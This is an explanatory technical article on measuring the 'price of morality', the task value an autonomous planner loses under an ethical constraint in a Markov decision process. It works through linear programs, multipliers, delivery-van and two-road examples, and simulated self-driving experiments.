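# Measuring the price of morality in constrained sequential decision-making

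## What the price of morality is

The price of morality is the loss of task performance that an autonomous system suffers when it has to obey an ethical constraint. For example, if a delivery van may not drive past a school and has to take a longer road, the extra minutes are the price. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020) defined the term in research on planning under uncertainty, where a designer models a task mathematically and a computer works out the best way to do it. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) calls the same loss the cost of compliance. Its agents scored about 16% lower in a survival game when they had to stop killing harmless animals.

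### The task as a Markov decision process

Planners often model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (where the van can be), actions (which way it can turn), transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each next state) and rewards (the points gained or lost at each step). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

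Suppose the van has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. It can drive three minutes to a corner and then three more down a street with a school on it. Or it can use the ring road, which takes ten minutes on a clear day and fifteen in a jam. Jams occur one day in five. Every minute has a reward of −1.

A policy is a rule that specifies the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state, including ones the van may never reach. A policy's task value is its expected total reward on the task alone. From the depot, the school street has a task value of −6. The ring road has a task value of −11, because it takes ten minutes, with a one-in-five chance of five more. Task value depends on where the van begins, so the model also includes a start state, or a probability for each possible one. Here the van starts at the depot.

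Many MDPs also discount later rewards. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a minute lost ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a minute lost now. Discounting keeps totals finite in tasks that never end. The van's trip ends, so its minutes can count in full.

The task-only optimum is the policy with the highest task value when no ethical constraint applies. Svegliato and his co-authors call it the optimal amoral policy. For the van, this policy is to take the school street.

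### Why keep ethics out of the reward

Now the van must also stay off the school street. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) notes that designers who express moral goals as rewards either give those goals their own reward function or combine them with the other goals in a single one. The single reward is easier because the designer just picks a penalty and subtracts it each time the van drives past the school.

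With a penalty of 6, the school street is worth −12 from the depot and the ring road −11, so the best policy takes the ring road. If jams occur three days in five, the ring road falls to −13 and the best policy goes past the school again, even though the penalty is unchanged. Even with the original traffic, a van that ends up at the corner after a wrong turn gets −9 for driving down the school street and −14 for going back and around, so the best policy drives past the school. Only a penalty above 11 keeps the van off the street wherever it is, and a designer has to solve the task to find that out.

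Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), object to the single reward because small changes to it can produce large changes in behaviour. They also object that it requires the designer to convert moral considerations into task units, when the two may have no common measure.

Research on autonomous driving shows how badly the conversion can go. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used nine published reward functions to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Even the most cautious one would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where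 real-world safety is the wrong standard. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The paper criticises bad rewards, though, and goes on to discuss how to design better ones.

Some requirements defeat every choice of weights. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a hub between them. It can linger in a region but not in the hub. Let a step in the hub earn 1 and try out weights for the regions:

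- With both weights below 1, the best policy keeps returning to the hub. That uses up half the time, and the two regions together need two thirds.
- With a weight above 1, the agent settles in the best-paid region and stays there.
- With both weights at exactly 1, all policies score the same, so the reward gives no reason to pick a compliant one.

Unequal weights leave one region unvisited. But a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step meets the requirement, which can be written directly as a constraint.

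In *Position*, which is about deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also argue that stated limits make designers more accountable than penalty weights do. An outsider can check a stated limit and see when someone raises it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez et al. accept penalties for soft preferences, where the designer wants a trade-off.

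Svegliato and his co-authors also ran an experiment in which they asked seven planning and robotics experts to make a simulated car follow a rule about speed and pedestrians, once by editing the reward and once by writing a separate ethical specification. The rule allowed one minor violation per trip on average and forbade the most dangerous combination outright. Every separate specification produced the fastest car that the rule allowed, while most of the edited rewards produced cars that broke the rule or drove more slowly than it required. Editing the reward took 45 minutes on average, compared with 24 for writing the specification. Seven people is a very small sample, however, and a rule that allows "at most one violation on average" fits the researchers' own method almost exactly.

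The case against a single reward is weaker when the designer computes the weight instead of guessing it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an algorithm that finds a weight at which every policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also optimal for the ethical part. For the van, any penalty above 11 would do. A designer who wants no violations at all can therefore get the same policy from a combined reward or a constraint. A constraint is still better when the requirement is to meet a set level, as in the monitoring task.

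Measuring the price of morality is a further reason to keep minutes and penalties apart. If both go into one total, a fall in that total could come from either, so the price needs a task value with no moral terms in it.

### A task model, an ethical context and a moral principle

The system of Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein has three parts. The task model, usually an MDP, contains what the system needs to do its job, such as a map, but nothing about right and wrong. The ethical context contains the information needed for moral judgements, such as which states are hazardous or how serious it is to neglect a given duty. The moral principle, written ρ, is a function that takes a policy and returns true or false.

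Because ρ applies to a whole policy, it can limit things that build up over a trip, such as the expected number of violations. An older design, the "ethical governor", checks only the immediate action, just before the machine carries it out. The three parts are also separable, so an engineer can change the map, or an ethicist the principle, without touching the other parts. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps a similar division, with the agent's mission in the reward and social and ethical norms added as constraints.

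The planner then looks for the policy π that maximises task value subject to ρ(π) being true. This policy is the constrained optimum, which the source papers call the optimal moral policy. In the van's case, the ethical context is a list containing one forbidden street, and ρ returns true for any policy that never enters that street from any state. The constrained optimum takes the ring road from the depot and turns back at the corner.

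### The definition of the price

The 2020 paper defines the price of morality, ψ, as

$$\psi = \lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho} - V^{\pi^*} \rVert_\infty$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the task-only optimum and $\pi^*_\rho$ is the constrained optimum. Each $V$ is a list of task values, one for each possible starting state. The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest absolute difference between matching entries in the two lists. The formula therefore gives the largest loss of task value from any starting state.

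| Where the van is | Task-only optimum | Constrained optimum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | −6 | −11 | 5 |
| Corner | −3 | −14 | 11 |

On the ring road the two policies do the same thing, so the loss is zero. The original definition takes the largest loss over all states, which gives a price of 11 minutes. This worst-state price differs from the start-state price, measured from where the task begins, which is 5 minutes. The gap is a little odd, since a van that leaves the depot and obeys the rule never reaches the corner. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, acknowledge that one could use the mean, median or sum instead, and defend the maximum as the conservative choice.

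The price is zero when the task-only optimum already satisfies the principle. If no policy satisfies the principle, the system has no constrained optimum and hence no price. Svegliato and his co-authors call such a system unrealizable. They advise its designers to reconsider the moral implications, and to alter the task model or the ethical context only if that seems safe. A system can be realizable and still fail at its task. If every road to the customer ran past a school, a van could obey the rule by waiting at the depot forever, but the loss would grow with every minute of waiting.

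The paper's example is a robot in a library, represented as a grid. The robot has to get from a start square to a goal square by moving up, down, left or right, with a small chance of slipping sideways. Its ethics follow W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, in which an act is right or wrong depending on how it fulfils several basic duties that can conflict. The robot's two duties are Quiet Operation (not being too loud) and Personal Space (not coming too close to people). Neglecting a duty in a given state incurs a penalty, and the moral principle requires the expected total penalty over the trip to stay within a tolerance. The penalties are separate from the reward and only limit which policies the robot may use.

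The task-only optimum takes the short path, while the constrained optimum takes the longer one, at a price of 12.7, or 15.2%. The paper does not specify the base for this percentage. In their 2021 driving experiments, the same researchers divide the price by the value of the task-only optimum. If they did so here, that value had a magnitude of about 84. The paper also does not give the penalties or the tolerance, so the figure is better read as an illustration of the idea than as a finding about library robots.

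### The prices of anarchy and fairness

The name resembles two older terms, the price of anarchy and the price of fairness. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of a paper from a decade earlier, studies how much a network loses when its users act selfishly. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium (an outcome that no user can improve on by changing only their own choice) divided by the lowest cost a coordinator could achieve. For traffic over two identical links, this ratio is at most 3/2. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) studies what a central planner gives up by dividing resources fairly, measured as the relative loss of total utility.

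The price of morality is closer to the price of fairness, because both measure how much a single planner loses under a deliberate restriction. Unlike the other two, which are relative measures, it is a difference, so its size depends on the units of the reward. It also assumes the best behaviour that the rules permit. Measured from the start state, it is therefore the smallest loss any compliant policy can have, and a compliant system that plans badly loses more. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) separates the best and worst cases for allocations, with an ordinary price for the best fair allocation and a "strong" price for the worst.

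### What the number leaves out

The price measures only lost task value. The van loses the same five minutes whether three hundred children are leaving the school or the building is empty for the holidays. A high price is therefore not evidence that a constraint is too strict, since the harm it prevents may be far greater, nor is a low price evidence that it does much good.

Singh and her or his co-authors' game offers a case in which the loss is equal and the conduct is not.

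Singh and colleagues set a limit on how much wood an agent may cut in each game. They trained some agents to stay within the limit in every game and others to stay within it on average. One agent of each kind had nearly the same mean score, about 34.5, compared with 37 for an unconstrained agent. The agent trained to meet the limit in every game exceeded it by more than one unit in 10% of its games, while the one trained to meet it on average did so in 55%. The gap is wide, but the exact percentages are uncertain because each method had three training runs, one of which collapsed.

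The price of morality also covers only what the designer wrote into the ethical context. Svegliato and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car whose ethical framework includes pedestrians but not wildlife. They want the owner's manual to disclose the omission, because the car's behaviour would not reflect any concern for animals. The price of morality calculated for that car would not reflect any either.

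## How to compute and report the price

To compute the price of morality, a planner solves the same task twice, once without the ethical constraint and once with it, and compares the two task values. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the task reward, with no moral terms in it, and do not change it afterwards.
2. Solve the task without the constraint to find the task-only optimum.
3. Check that at least one policy satisfies the constraint.
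4. Solve the task with the constraint to find the constrained optimum.
5. Subtract the constrained task value from the task-only one.
6. Report the difference, along with the choices behind it.

Two analysts can follow all six steps for the same car and the same rule and still get different prices. This can happen if one measures from the start of the trip and the other from the worst state, or if only one lets the car choose at random.

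### The linear program

If the task has a finite number of states and actions, linear programming can find both optima exactly. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to equations and inequalities that are also weighted sums. The unknowns here are occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the system takes action *a* in state *s* over the whole task, with later times counting for less if the task uses discounting. Svegliato and colleagues write the task in this form:

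$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0$$

Here *r* is the expected reward, *d*(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, *P* gives the transition probabilities and γ is the discount factor. The equation ensures that the system acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Without further constraints, the solution is the task-only optimum.

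The ethical constraint enters as extra lines. A limit on expected penalties needs just one:

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le \tau$$

where *c*(s, a) is the expected penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* and τ is the tolerance. A ban on certain states sets μ(s, a) to zero for every action that might lead into one of them. Svegliato and colleagues also have a constraint that allows only actions found in a set of example trips, and it sets the counts of all other actions to zero. As published, that constraint also caps each allowed count at 1, which would wrongly restrict a system that has to pass through the same state several times.

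To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides each count by the total for its state. If the car is on a certain road 0.8 times per trip on average and speeds there 0.6 times, the policy is to speed on that road with probability 0.75.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) solves a small problem of this kind exactly. A factory can run on dirty or clean energy and has a carbon budget. The budget is more a legal or environmental limit than a moral one, but the calculation is the same. With 18 states and 8 actions, the program solves for 144 counts. Without the budget, the factory earns a discounted profit of 273.0. The budget caps emissions at 30% of what the factory would otherwise produce, and the best profit within it is 186.4. The price of the budget is 86.6, or about 32% of the unconstrained profit.

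### A car on two roads

A smaller example can be solved by hand. On each trip, a car is on road A with probability 0.8 or road B with probability 0.2. On either road, it can obey a traffic rule or break it. Breaking the rule saves 5 minutes on A and 12 minutes on B, and adds 5 penalty points on both. A budget limits the expected number of points per trip, and there is no discounting.

Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the expected number of times per trip that the car breaks the rule on each road. The linear program then shrinks to

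$$\max\ 5x_A + 12x_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_A \le 0.8,\quad 0 \le x_B \le 0.2,\quad 5x_A + 5x_B \le \text{budget}$$

The limits of 0.8 and 0.2 come from the bookkeeping equation, since the car cannot break the rule on a road more often than it encounters that road. The task-only optimum breaks the rule on both roads, saves 6.4 minutes per trip on average, and scores 5 points.

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it has only four options here. The table gives the best one for each budget, with prices in minutes.

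| Budget | Best deterministic policy | Start-state price | Worst-state price | Start-state price if the car may randomize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Obey on both roads | 6.4 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 1 | Break the rule on B only | 4.0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Break the rule on A only | 2.4 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Break the rule on both roads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 1, the car can break the rule on B, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. With a budget of 4, it can break the rule on A instead, but not on both. Breaking it on A saves an average of 4 minutes per trip, compared with 2.4 for B, so under the best policy the car now breaks the rule on A and obeys it on B, where obeying adds 12 minutes.

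Loosening the budget from 1 to 4 thus lowers the start-state price but raises the worst-state price from 5 minutes to 12. Anyone who looked only at the worst-state price would think the stricter budget had the lower price. Nashed and colleagues also found in lane-merging simulations that the worst-state price does not always fall when the tolerance rises.

### Randomizing and the form of the limit

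With a budget of 4, the deterministic car cannot use its allowance well. If the car may randomize, it always breaks the rule on B, which uses 1 point, and breaks it three times in four on A, which uses the other 3. It then loses 5 minutes on one trip in five, an average of 1.0 minute per trip. The worst-state price drops from 12 minutes to 1.25.

The reported price can depend on how software reads the policy off the counts. Svegliato and colleagues give two options, keeping the proportions or taking the most frequent action in each state. At a budget of 4, the most frequent action on both roads is to break the rule, so a planner that used the second option would report a price of zero for a car that scores 5 points and exceeds its budget.

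Rawat notes that with *K* constraints of this kind, some optimal policy mixes at most *K* + 1 deterministic policies. The car has one budget and mixes two policies, following "break the rule on B only" on a quarter of its trips and "break the rule on both" on the rest.

The gain from mixing can be large. In another of Rawat's examples, the owner of an engine that wears out may replace it in at most 20% of periods, with later periods discounted. The best deterministic policy within that limit never replaces the engine and earns 3.45, while a policy that replaces a worn engine about 41% of the time earns 4.67. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) compares deterministic and randomized policies at 100 budget levels per problem, for planners that cannot see the full state. On tasks with no fixed end, requiring policies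 to be deterministic made many of them substantially worse.

There are still good reasons to rule out randomizing. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and the 2022 paper mentions medical decisions. But while linear programming finds the best randomized policy efficiently, finding the best deterministic policy under an expected budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. McMahan's algorithm gets as close to the best deterministic policy as the user wants, in polynomial time, if there is a single constraint of a suitable type.

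McMahan also distinguishes limits that hold on average, on every run ("almost sure"), and at every moment of every run ("anytime"). The difference between the last two matters when a system can replenish what it has used. For example, a car that refuels may finish a trip with petrol to spare even though it ran out on the way.

On the two roads, a budget of 4 points per trip on average gives a price of 1.0 minute. If the limit of 4 points applies to every trip, the car can never break the rule, because one violation scores 5, and the price rises to 6.4 minutes. In a report, "a tolerance of 4" alone could mean either limit.

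### The marginal price

The marginal price is the task value gained by loosening the tolerance by one unit. On the two roads, a car that may randomize spends its first points on B, where 5 points buy 12 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per point. It meets B on only one trip in five, so it can use only 1 point per trip there. Further points go to A, where each buys 1.0 minute, until the budget reaches 5 and the car breaks the rule everywhere. After that, more budget is worth nothing. For a budget *b*, the start-state price is therefore

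$$\text{price}(b) = \begin{cases} 6.4 - 2.4b & 0 \le b \le 1 \\ 5 - b & 1 \le b \le 5 \\ 0 & b \ge 5 \end{cases}$$

The straight segments and the kinks between them are typical of linear programs. *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) states that when a linear program minimises a cost, the optimal cost is convex and piecewise linear in the limits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) similarly proves that a learning agent's best task value is a concave function of the constraint levels. Each extra unit of tolerance is therefore worth no more than the one before.

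Deterministic policies do not follow this pattern. The deterministic car's price is 6.4 minutes for budgets below 1, 4.0 from 1 up to 4, 2.4 from 4 up to 5, and zero at 5. Raising the budget from 4 to 5 lowers the price by 2.4 minutes, as much as raising it from 0 to 1. Between these drops, a slightly larger budget doesn't change the price, so for such a car the full list of prices is more useful than a marginal price.

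A linear-programming solver returns the marginal price along with the policy, as a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier, λ, is a charge per unit of penalty that turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - \tau\big)$$

Here *V* is the task value from the start and *C* is the expected penalty. If λ is too low, the policy with the highest *L* exceeds the tolerance. If λ is too high, that policy loses task value by complying more strictly than the tolerance requires. At the right λ, the constrained optimum is among the policies that maximise *L*. Rawat shows that this λ is also the rate at which the best task value rises as the tolerance increases.

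At a budget of 4, the car's multiplier λ is 1.0. Breaking the rule on A saves 5 minutes and adds a penalty of 5, so breaking and obeying the rule there are equally good. A single reward with this penalty would make the car break the rule on B but would not determine how often it does so on A. No penalty weight leads to the best deterministic policy for that budget, which breaks the rule on A and obeys it on B, because breaking it on A is optimal only if λ is at most 1.0 and obeying it on B is optimal only if λ is at least 2.4.

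Rawat's factory has a multiplier of 1.20 because clean energy costs 3 more per unit of output than dirty energy and emits 2.5 fewer tons of carbon. One more ton of carbon budget lets the factory switch 0.4 units of output back to dirty energy, which saves 0.4 × 3 = 1.20.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a multiplier predicts the effect of small changes only. At a budget just above zero, the car's multiplier is 2.4, which suggests that two more points would save 4.8 minutes. They save about 3.4, because the car runs out of trips on road B. The same text notes that a constraint that doesn't affect the solution has a multiplier of zero, and relaxing it slightly gains nothing.

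Multipliers are also ambiguous at a kink. At a budget of exactly 1, adding a point gains 1.0 minute and removing one loses 2.4, so a solver may return any multiplier between 1.0 and 2.4. At a budget of 0, it may return any number from 2.4 upwards, because no car can score below zero, which leaves the multiplier with no upper limit. An analyst who wants the marginal price of relaxing a total ban should therefore solve the task again with a slightly larger budget and take the difference. Rawat checks the engine example this way, moving the limit slightly up and down, and gets the same slope as the multiplier.

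### Constraints that no policy can satisfy

An unrealizable constraint has no price, so the check in step 3 comes before the subtraction. The simplest check is to ignore the task reward and find the policy with the lowest expected penalty. That penalty is the smallest budget any policy can meet. In the two-road example, the lowest penalty is 0. If roadworks left no lawful way along B, it would be 1, and any smaller budget would be unrealizable.

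Constraints that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the two-road car has a budget of 1 point and must also lose no more than 3 minutes per trip on average. It loses at least 4 minutes with 1 point, and it needs 2 points to lose only 3.

*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes an algorithm that, when no policy meets the constraints, converges on the smallest shift of the constraint set that would make them satisfiable. A designer can then see in which direction to relax them. The shift is smallest in the geometry of the problem, and it may give up the requirement that matters most. The algorithm also returns the policy that comes closest to complying. Subtracting that policy's task value from the task-only value does not give a price of morality, because the policy breaks the rules.

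Nashed and colleagues consider it an advantage that a system can turn out to be unrealizable, because this makes developers reconsider their technical approach and whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. A planner with a penalty in its reward would return a policy in the same situation and give no warning.

### Which states to count

Besides the worst-state and start-state prices, one can report the mean, median or sum of the losses across states. The delivery van loses 5 minutes at the depot, 11 at the corner and none on the ring road, so the mean is 5.3 minutes, the median 5 and the sum 16.

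The maximum is conservative and sensitive to outliers. Nashed and colleagues chose it partly for this sensitivity, because an average can hide a badly affected state.

Another weakness of the mean, median and sum is that they depend on how the designer divides the world into states. If the model has separate states for a clear ring road and a jammed one, the mean falls to 4 and the median to 2.5. If it instead has separate states for two lanes at the corner, the sum rises to 27. The van drives the same way in both cases, and neither the maximum nor the loss at the depot changes.

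However, the worst-state price does not account for how likely a state is. On the two roads, a loss of 12 minutes would count the same even if the car met road B only once in a thousand trips. The worst-state price can also rise when the constraint loosens, as it did between budgets of 1 and 4. The start-state price is better for comparing tolerances. It cannot rise in this way because, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, loosening a constraint never lowers the best task value from the start. The worst-state price is still useful for checking whether a low average hides a large loss in some state, especially if the report names that state and gives the probability of reaching it.

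### States the policy never reaches

A linear program can leave the worst-state price undefined. The van starts at the depot and takes the ring road, so it never visits the corner and every count there is zero. Dividing a count by the state's total is then zero divided by zero. Tercan and Ozay note that the policy may take any action in such a state, because the system never reaches it.

This has no effect on the start-state price, because the van behaves the same on every trip from the depot whichever action the software fills in at the corner. The worst-state price, however, depends on that arbitrary choice. If the software fills in "turn back", the price is 11 minutes. If it fills in "drive past the school", the van loses nothing at the corner and the price is the 5 minutes lost at the depot. If it fills in "wait", the loss has no limit.

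The gap also affects compliance. In the framework of Svegliato and colleagues, a ban on certain states applies to the policy's action in every state. But their linear program multiplies the ban by the occupancy measure, so it holds automatically wherever that measure is zero. A van that unexpectedly ended up at the corner could drive past the school, even though its policy satisfied every constraint in the program. Their driving simulations always start at one location, so the program leaves the action in some states unconstrained unless the software chooses it by a separate rule.

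The task-only optimum also needs to specify the best action in every state, which standard dynamic programming works out. A program that starts only at the depot doesn't determine the best action in states the van never visits, so its "optimal" policy could do worse there than the constrained one. This error wouldn't show in the price, because the definition takes absolute differences.

It also works for outright bans, once the planner has deleted the forbidden actions. It does not work for budgets because, as *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) explains, the states share a limited resource, so the planner cannot choose each state's action independently. The planner can add the remaining resources to each state's description, but then the number of states grows exponentially with the number of resources.

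As a result, the best policy under a budget depends on where the system starts. On the two roads with a budget of 1, the car always breaks the rule on B. If it met the two roads equally often, that policy would score 2.5 points, which is over the budget. The best policy within the budget would break the rule on B only 40% of the time, and the start-state price would be 6.1 minutes instead of 4.0.

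Tercan and Ozay show the same effect with a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright within limits on energy use and on time spent under water. They solved the task for a pendulum that usually starts near the top and tried the resulting policy on 100 random start distributions. It met the limits and came within 0.01 of the best possible value in about a third of them. The policy for a uniform start distribution did so in about half. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little energy, so its policy can waste energy in other positions and still meet the limit on average energy use.

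Their paper also shows how to bound the price for any other start or tolerance without solving the task again. The multipliers from one solution give an upper limit on the best task value, and hence a lower limit on the price. On 100 randomly generated problems, the upper limit was typically within 0.3% of the true value, even for starts very different from the original. The limit is looser when the car's budget changes. The solution at a budget of 4 implies a price of at least 5.0 minutes at a budget of 0, where the true price is 6.4 minutes.

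An analyst who wants a worst-state price under a budget therefore has to choose a convention. The analyst can keep the policy computed from the start and count only the states it can reach, or solve the task again from each state with a fresh budget. For a car that may randomize with a budget of 1, keeping the original policy gives a worst-state price of 5 minutes. A fresh budget raises it to 9.6 minutes, because a car that is certain to be on B can then break the rule only one time in five.

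### Percentages, units and discounting

Many papers give the price as a percentage, which depends on where the reward has its zero. Suppose a constraint lengthens a trip from 60 minutes to 70. The task value falls by 10 under all three rewards below, but the percentage differs. If the reward is −1 per minute, the task value falls from −60 to −70, a loss of 16.7%. If the reward is 100 minus the number of minutes, it falls from 40 to 30, a loss of 25%. If the reward is 60 minus the number of minutes, the task-only optimum has a value of zero, so the percentage is undefined.

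Changing the unit of reward changes the absolute difference but not the percentage. If the reward counts seconds, for example, the difference becomes 600. An absolute price should therefore be reported with its unit, and a percentage with the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant to the reward for each minute, rather than for each trip, changes the task, because a van that earned 2 points per minute on the road would have a reason to drive slowly.

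A percentage also needs a stated starting point, with both the loss and the trip time measured from there. The van's loss at the depot is 83% of its 6-minute trip, and its loss at the corner is 367% of the 3 minutes it had left. Dividing the loss at the corner by the 6 minutes from the depot gives 183%, which does not describe any trip because the two numbers have different starting points.

Research on safe learning often normalizes returns, which fixes both the zero and the unit of the scale. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) scores each policy on a scale where 0 is the lowest return in the training data and 1 is the highest. It also divides the cost by the permitted limit, so a policy counts as safe if its average normalized cost is at most 1. If the trips in the data took between 60 and 110 minutes, the ten-minute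 delay is a loss of 0.2 under any of the rewards above. But the scale depends on the data, and adding a single 160-minute trip would halve the loss to 0.1.

Discounting also changes the figures. With a reward of −1 per minute and a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the 60-minute trip is worth about −45.3 and the 70-minute trip about −50.5. The price of the same ten-minute delay is now 5.2 discounted minutes, or 11.6% of the 60-minute trip's discounted time. An analyst can plan with discounting and then calculate the undiscounted time for both policies, which is easier to interpret.

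The tolerance also has a unit. Nashed and colleagues use tolerances that add to or subtract from the welfare of other road users, and note that a tolerance is meaningful only relative to the scale of that welfare. If different people's welfare is on different scales, they suggest normalizing it and stating the tolerance as a fraction between 0 and 1. The marginal price depends on both units. If each violation by the two-road car counted for 50 points instead of 5, the marginal price would fall from 2.4 minutes per point to 0.24, although the car would drive the same way.

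### What a report of a price must state

- The task reward, with its unit, its zero point and any discount factor.
- The start state, or the probability of each possible one.
- The constraint as a formula, including the penalties and the tolerance, and whether the limit applies on average, on every run or at every moment.
- Whether the policies may randomize, and whether an exact solver or a learning algorithm found them. For a learning algorithm, the report also needs the number of training runs and the spread of results.
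- The task values of both optima from the start, so that readers can work out their own percentages.
- The expected penalty of both optima. For the two-road car with a budget of 4, it falls from 5 points to 4 if the car may randomize.
- The start-state price in task units. If the report gives a percentage as well, it should say what the percentage is of.
- The worst-state price, the state where it occurs, the probability of reaching that state, and how the analyst treated states that the policy never reaches.
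- The price at several tolerances, or at least the marginal price, and whether that is for loosening or tightening the constraint.
- Any tolerances that turned out to be unrealizable, listed as having no price.

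## Route planning for a self-driving car

In their 2021 driving experiments, Svegliato and colleagues planned three trips across a simulated city, first with no ethical constraint and then under each of seven constraints. The 21 prices of morality range from 7.15% to 94.43%, and many of them follow from simple arithmetic about speed limits.

### The city and the seven constraints

City streets, county roads and highways, with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph respectively, connect places such as a home, a school, a train station and an office. At each place the car picks a road, and turning onto it takes 5 seconds. The car observes the pedestrian traffic only after turning. The traffic is light with a probability of 0.8 and heavy with a probability of 0.2. The car then picks one of three speeds: 10 mph below the limit, at the limit, or 10 mph above it. Every 10 mph of acceleration takes 2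 seconds, and cruising takes the length of the road divided by the speed. Waiting anywhere except at the destination takes 120 seconds.

The reward depends only on travel time, so under the task-only optimal policy, the car takes the quickest route and drives 10 mph above the speed limit all the way, even in heavy pedestrian traffic.

The constraints are named after three moral theories. Svegliato and his co-authors describe the constraints as simplified examples that may miss some of the theories' nuances.

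Divine command theory holds that an act is wrong if a divine being forbids it. In the experiment, the theory is represented as a list of forbidden states. In the hazardous states, H, the car is driving 10 mph above the limit on any road. In the inconsiderate states, I, it is driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic.

In the version based on prima facie duties, the car has two duties. It neglects "smooth operation" if it drives below the speed limit in light traffic. It neglects "careful operation" if it drives above the limit at any time, or at the limit in heavy traffic. The expected total penalty for a trip must stay within a tolerance of 3, 6 or 9. Neglecting careful operation carries the higher penalty, but the paper does not give the amounts, so it is unclear how much speeding a tolerance of 9 allows.

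Under virtue ethics, an act is right if a virtuous person would do it. Here, the car has to follow example trips. In the cautious trips, C, the car keeps to the speed limit in light traffic and drives 10 mph below it in heavy traffic. In the proactive trips, P, it avoids all highways and two places full of students, the School and the College.

The prices are percentages of the value of the task-only optimum. The symbol ∪ joins two sets.

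| Constraint | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Divine command theory | H | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Divine command theory | H ∪ I | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
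| Virtue ethics | C | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Virtue ethics | C ∪ P | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

### Working out the sizes by hand

A car that slows from 85 to 75 mph on a highway takes 85/75 times as long to cover the same distance, or 13% longer. Slowing by the same 10 mph on a slow road increases travel time by a much larger percentage. The next table gives the extra cruising time compared with driving 10 mph above the limit.

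| Road | Always at the limit | At the limit in light traffic, 10 mph below it in heavy traffic | Always 10 mph below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 13% | 17% | 31% |
| County road | 22% | 29% | 57% |
| City street | 40% | 59% | 133% |

The first column of percentages is for H and the second is for H ∪ I. C has the same prices as H ∪ I because the fastest driving allowed is the same under both.

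All three prices of H are towards the lower end of the range from 13% to 40%, partly because of highways and fixed delays. Suppose a trip consists of half a mile of city street, half a mile of county road and a mile of highway, and the car starts each road from a standstill. At 10 mph above the limit, the trip takes 176.5 seconds: 126.5 cruising, 35 accelerating and 15 turning. At the limit, it takes 204 seconds, which is 15.6% longer: 160 cruising, 29 accelerating and 15 turning. If the car also slows down in heavy traffic, the average rises to 216.2 seconds, or 22.5% longer. The experiment's prices for task 2 are similar, at 15.33% and 22.35%, so the hypothetical trip shows that ordinary distances are enough to produce prices of this size.

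The prices for the two duties fall as the tolerance rises. With a tolerance of zero, the car would have to drive exactly as C requires, so the price on task 1 would be 21.13%. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 lowers that price by 5.06 percentage points, from 3 to 6 by another 4.11, and from 6 to 9 by another 4.05. The reductions also shrink on the other two tasks, as expected for a linear program that allows randomized policies.

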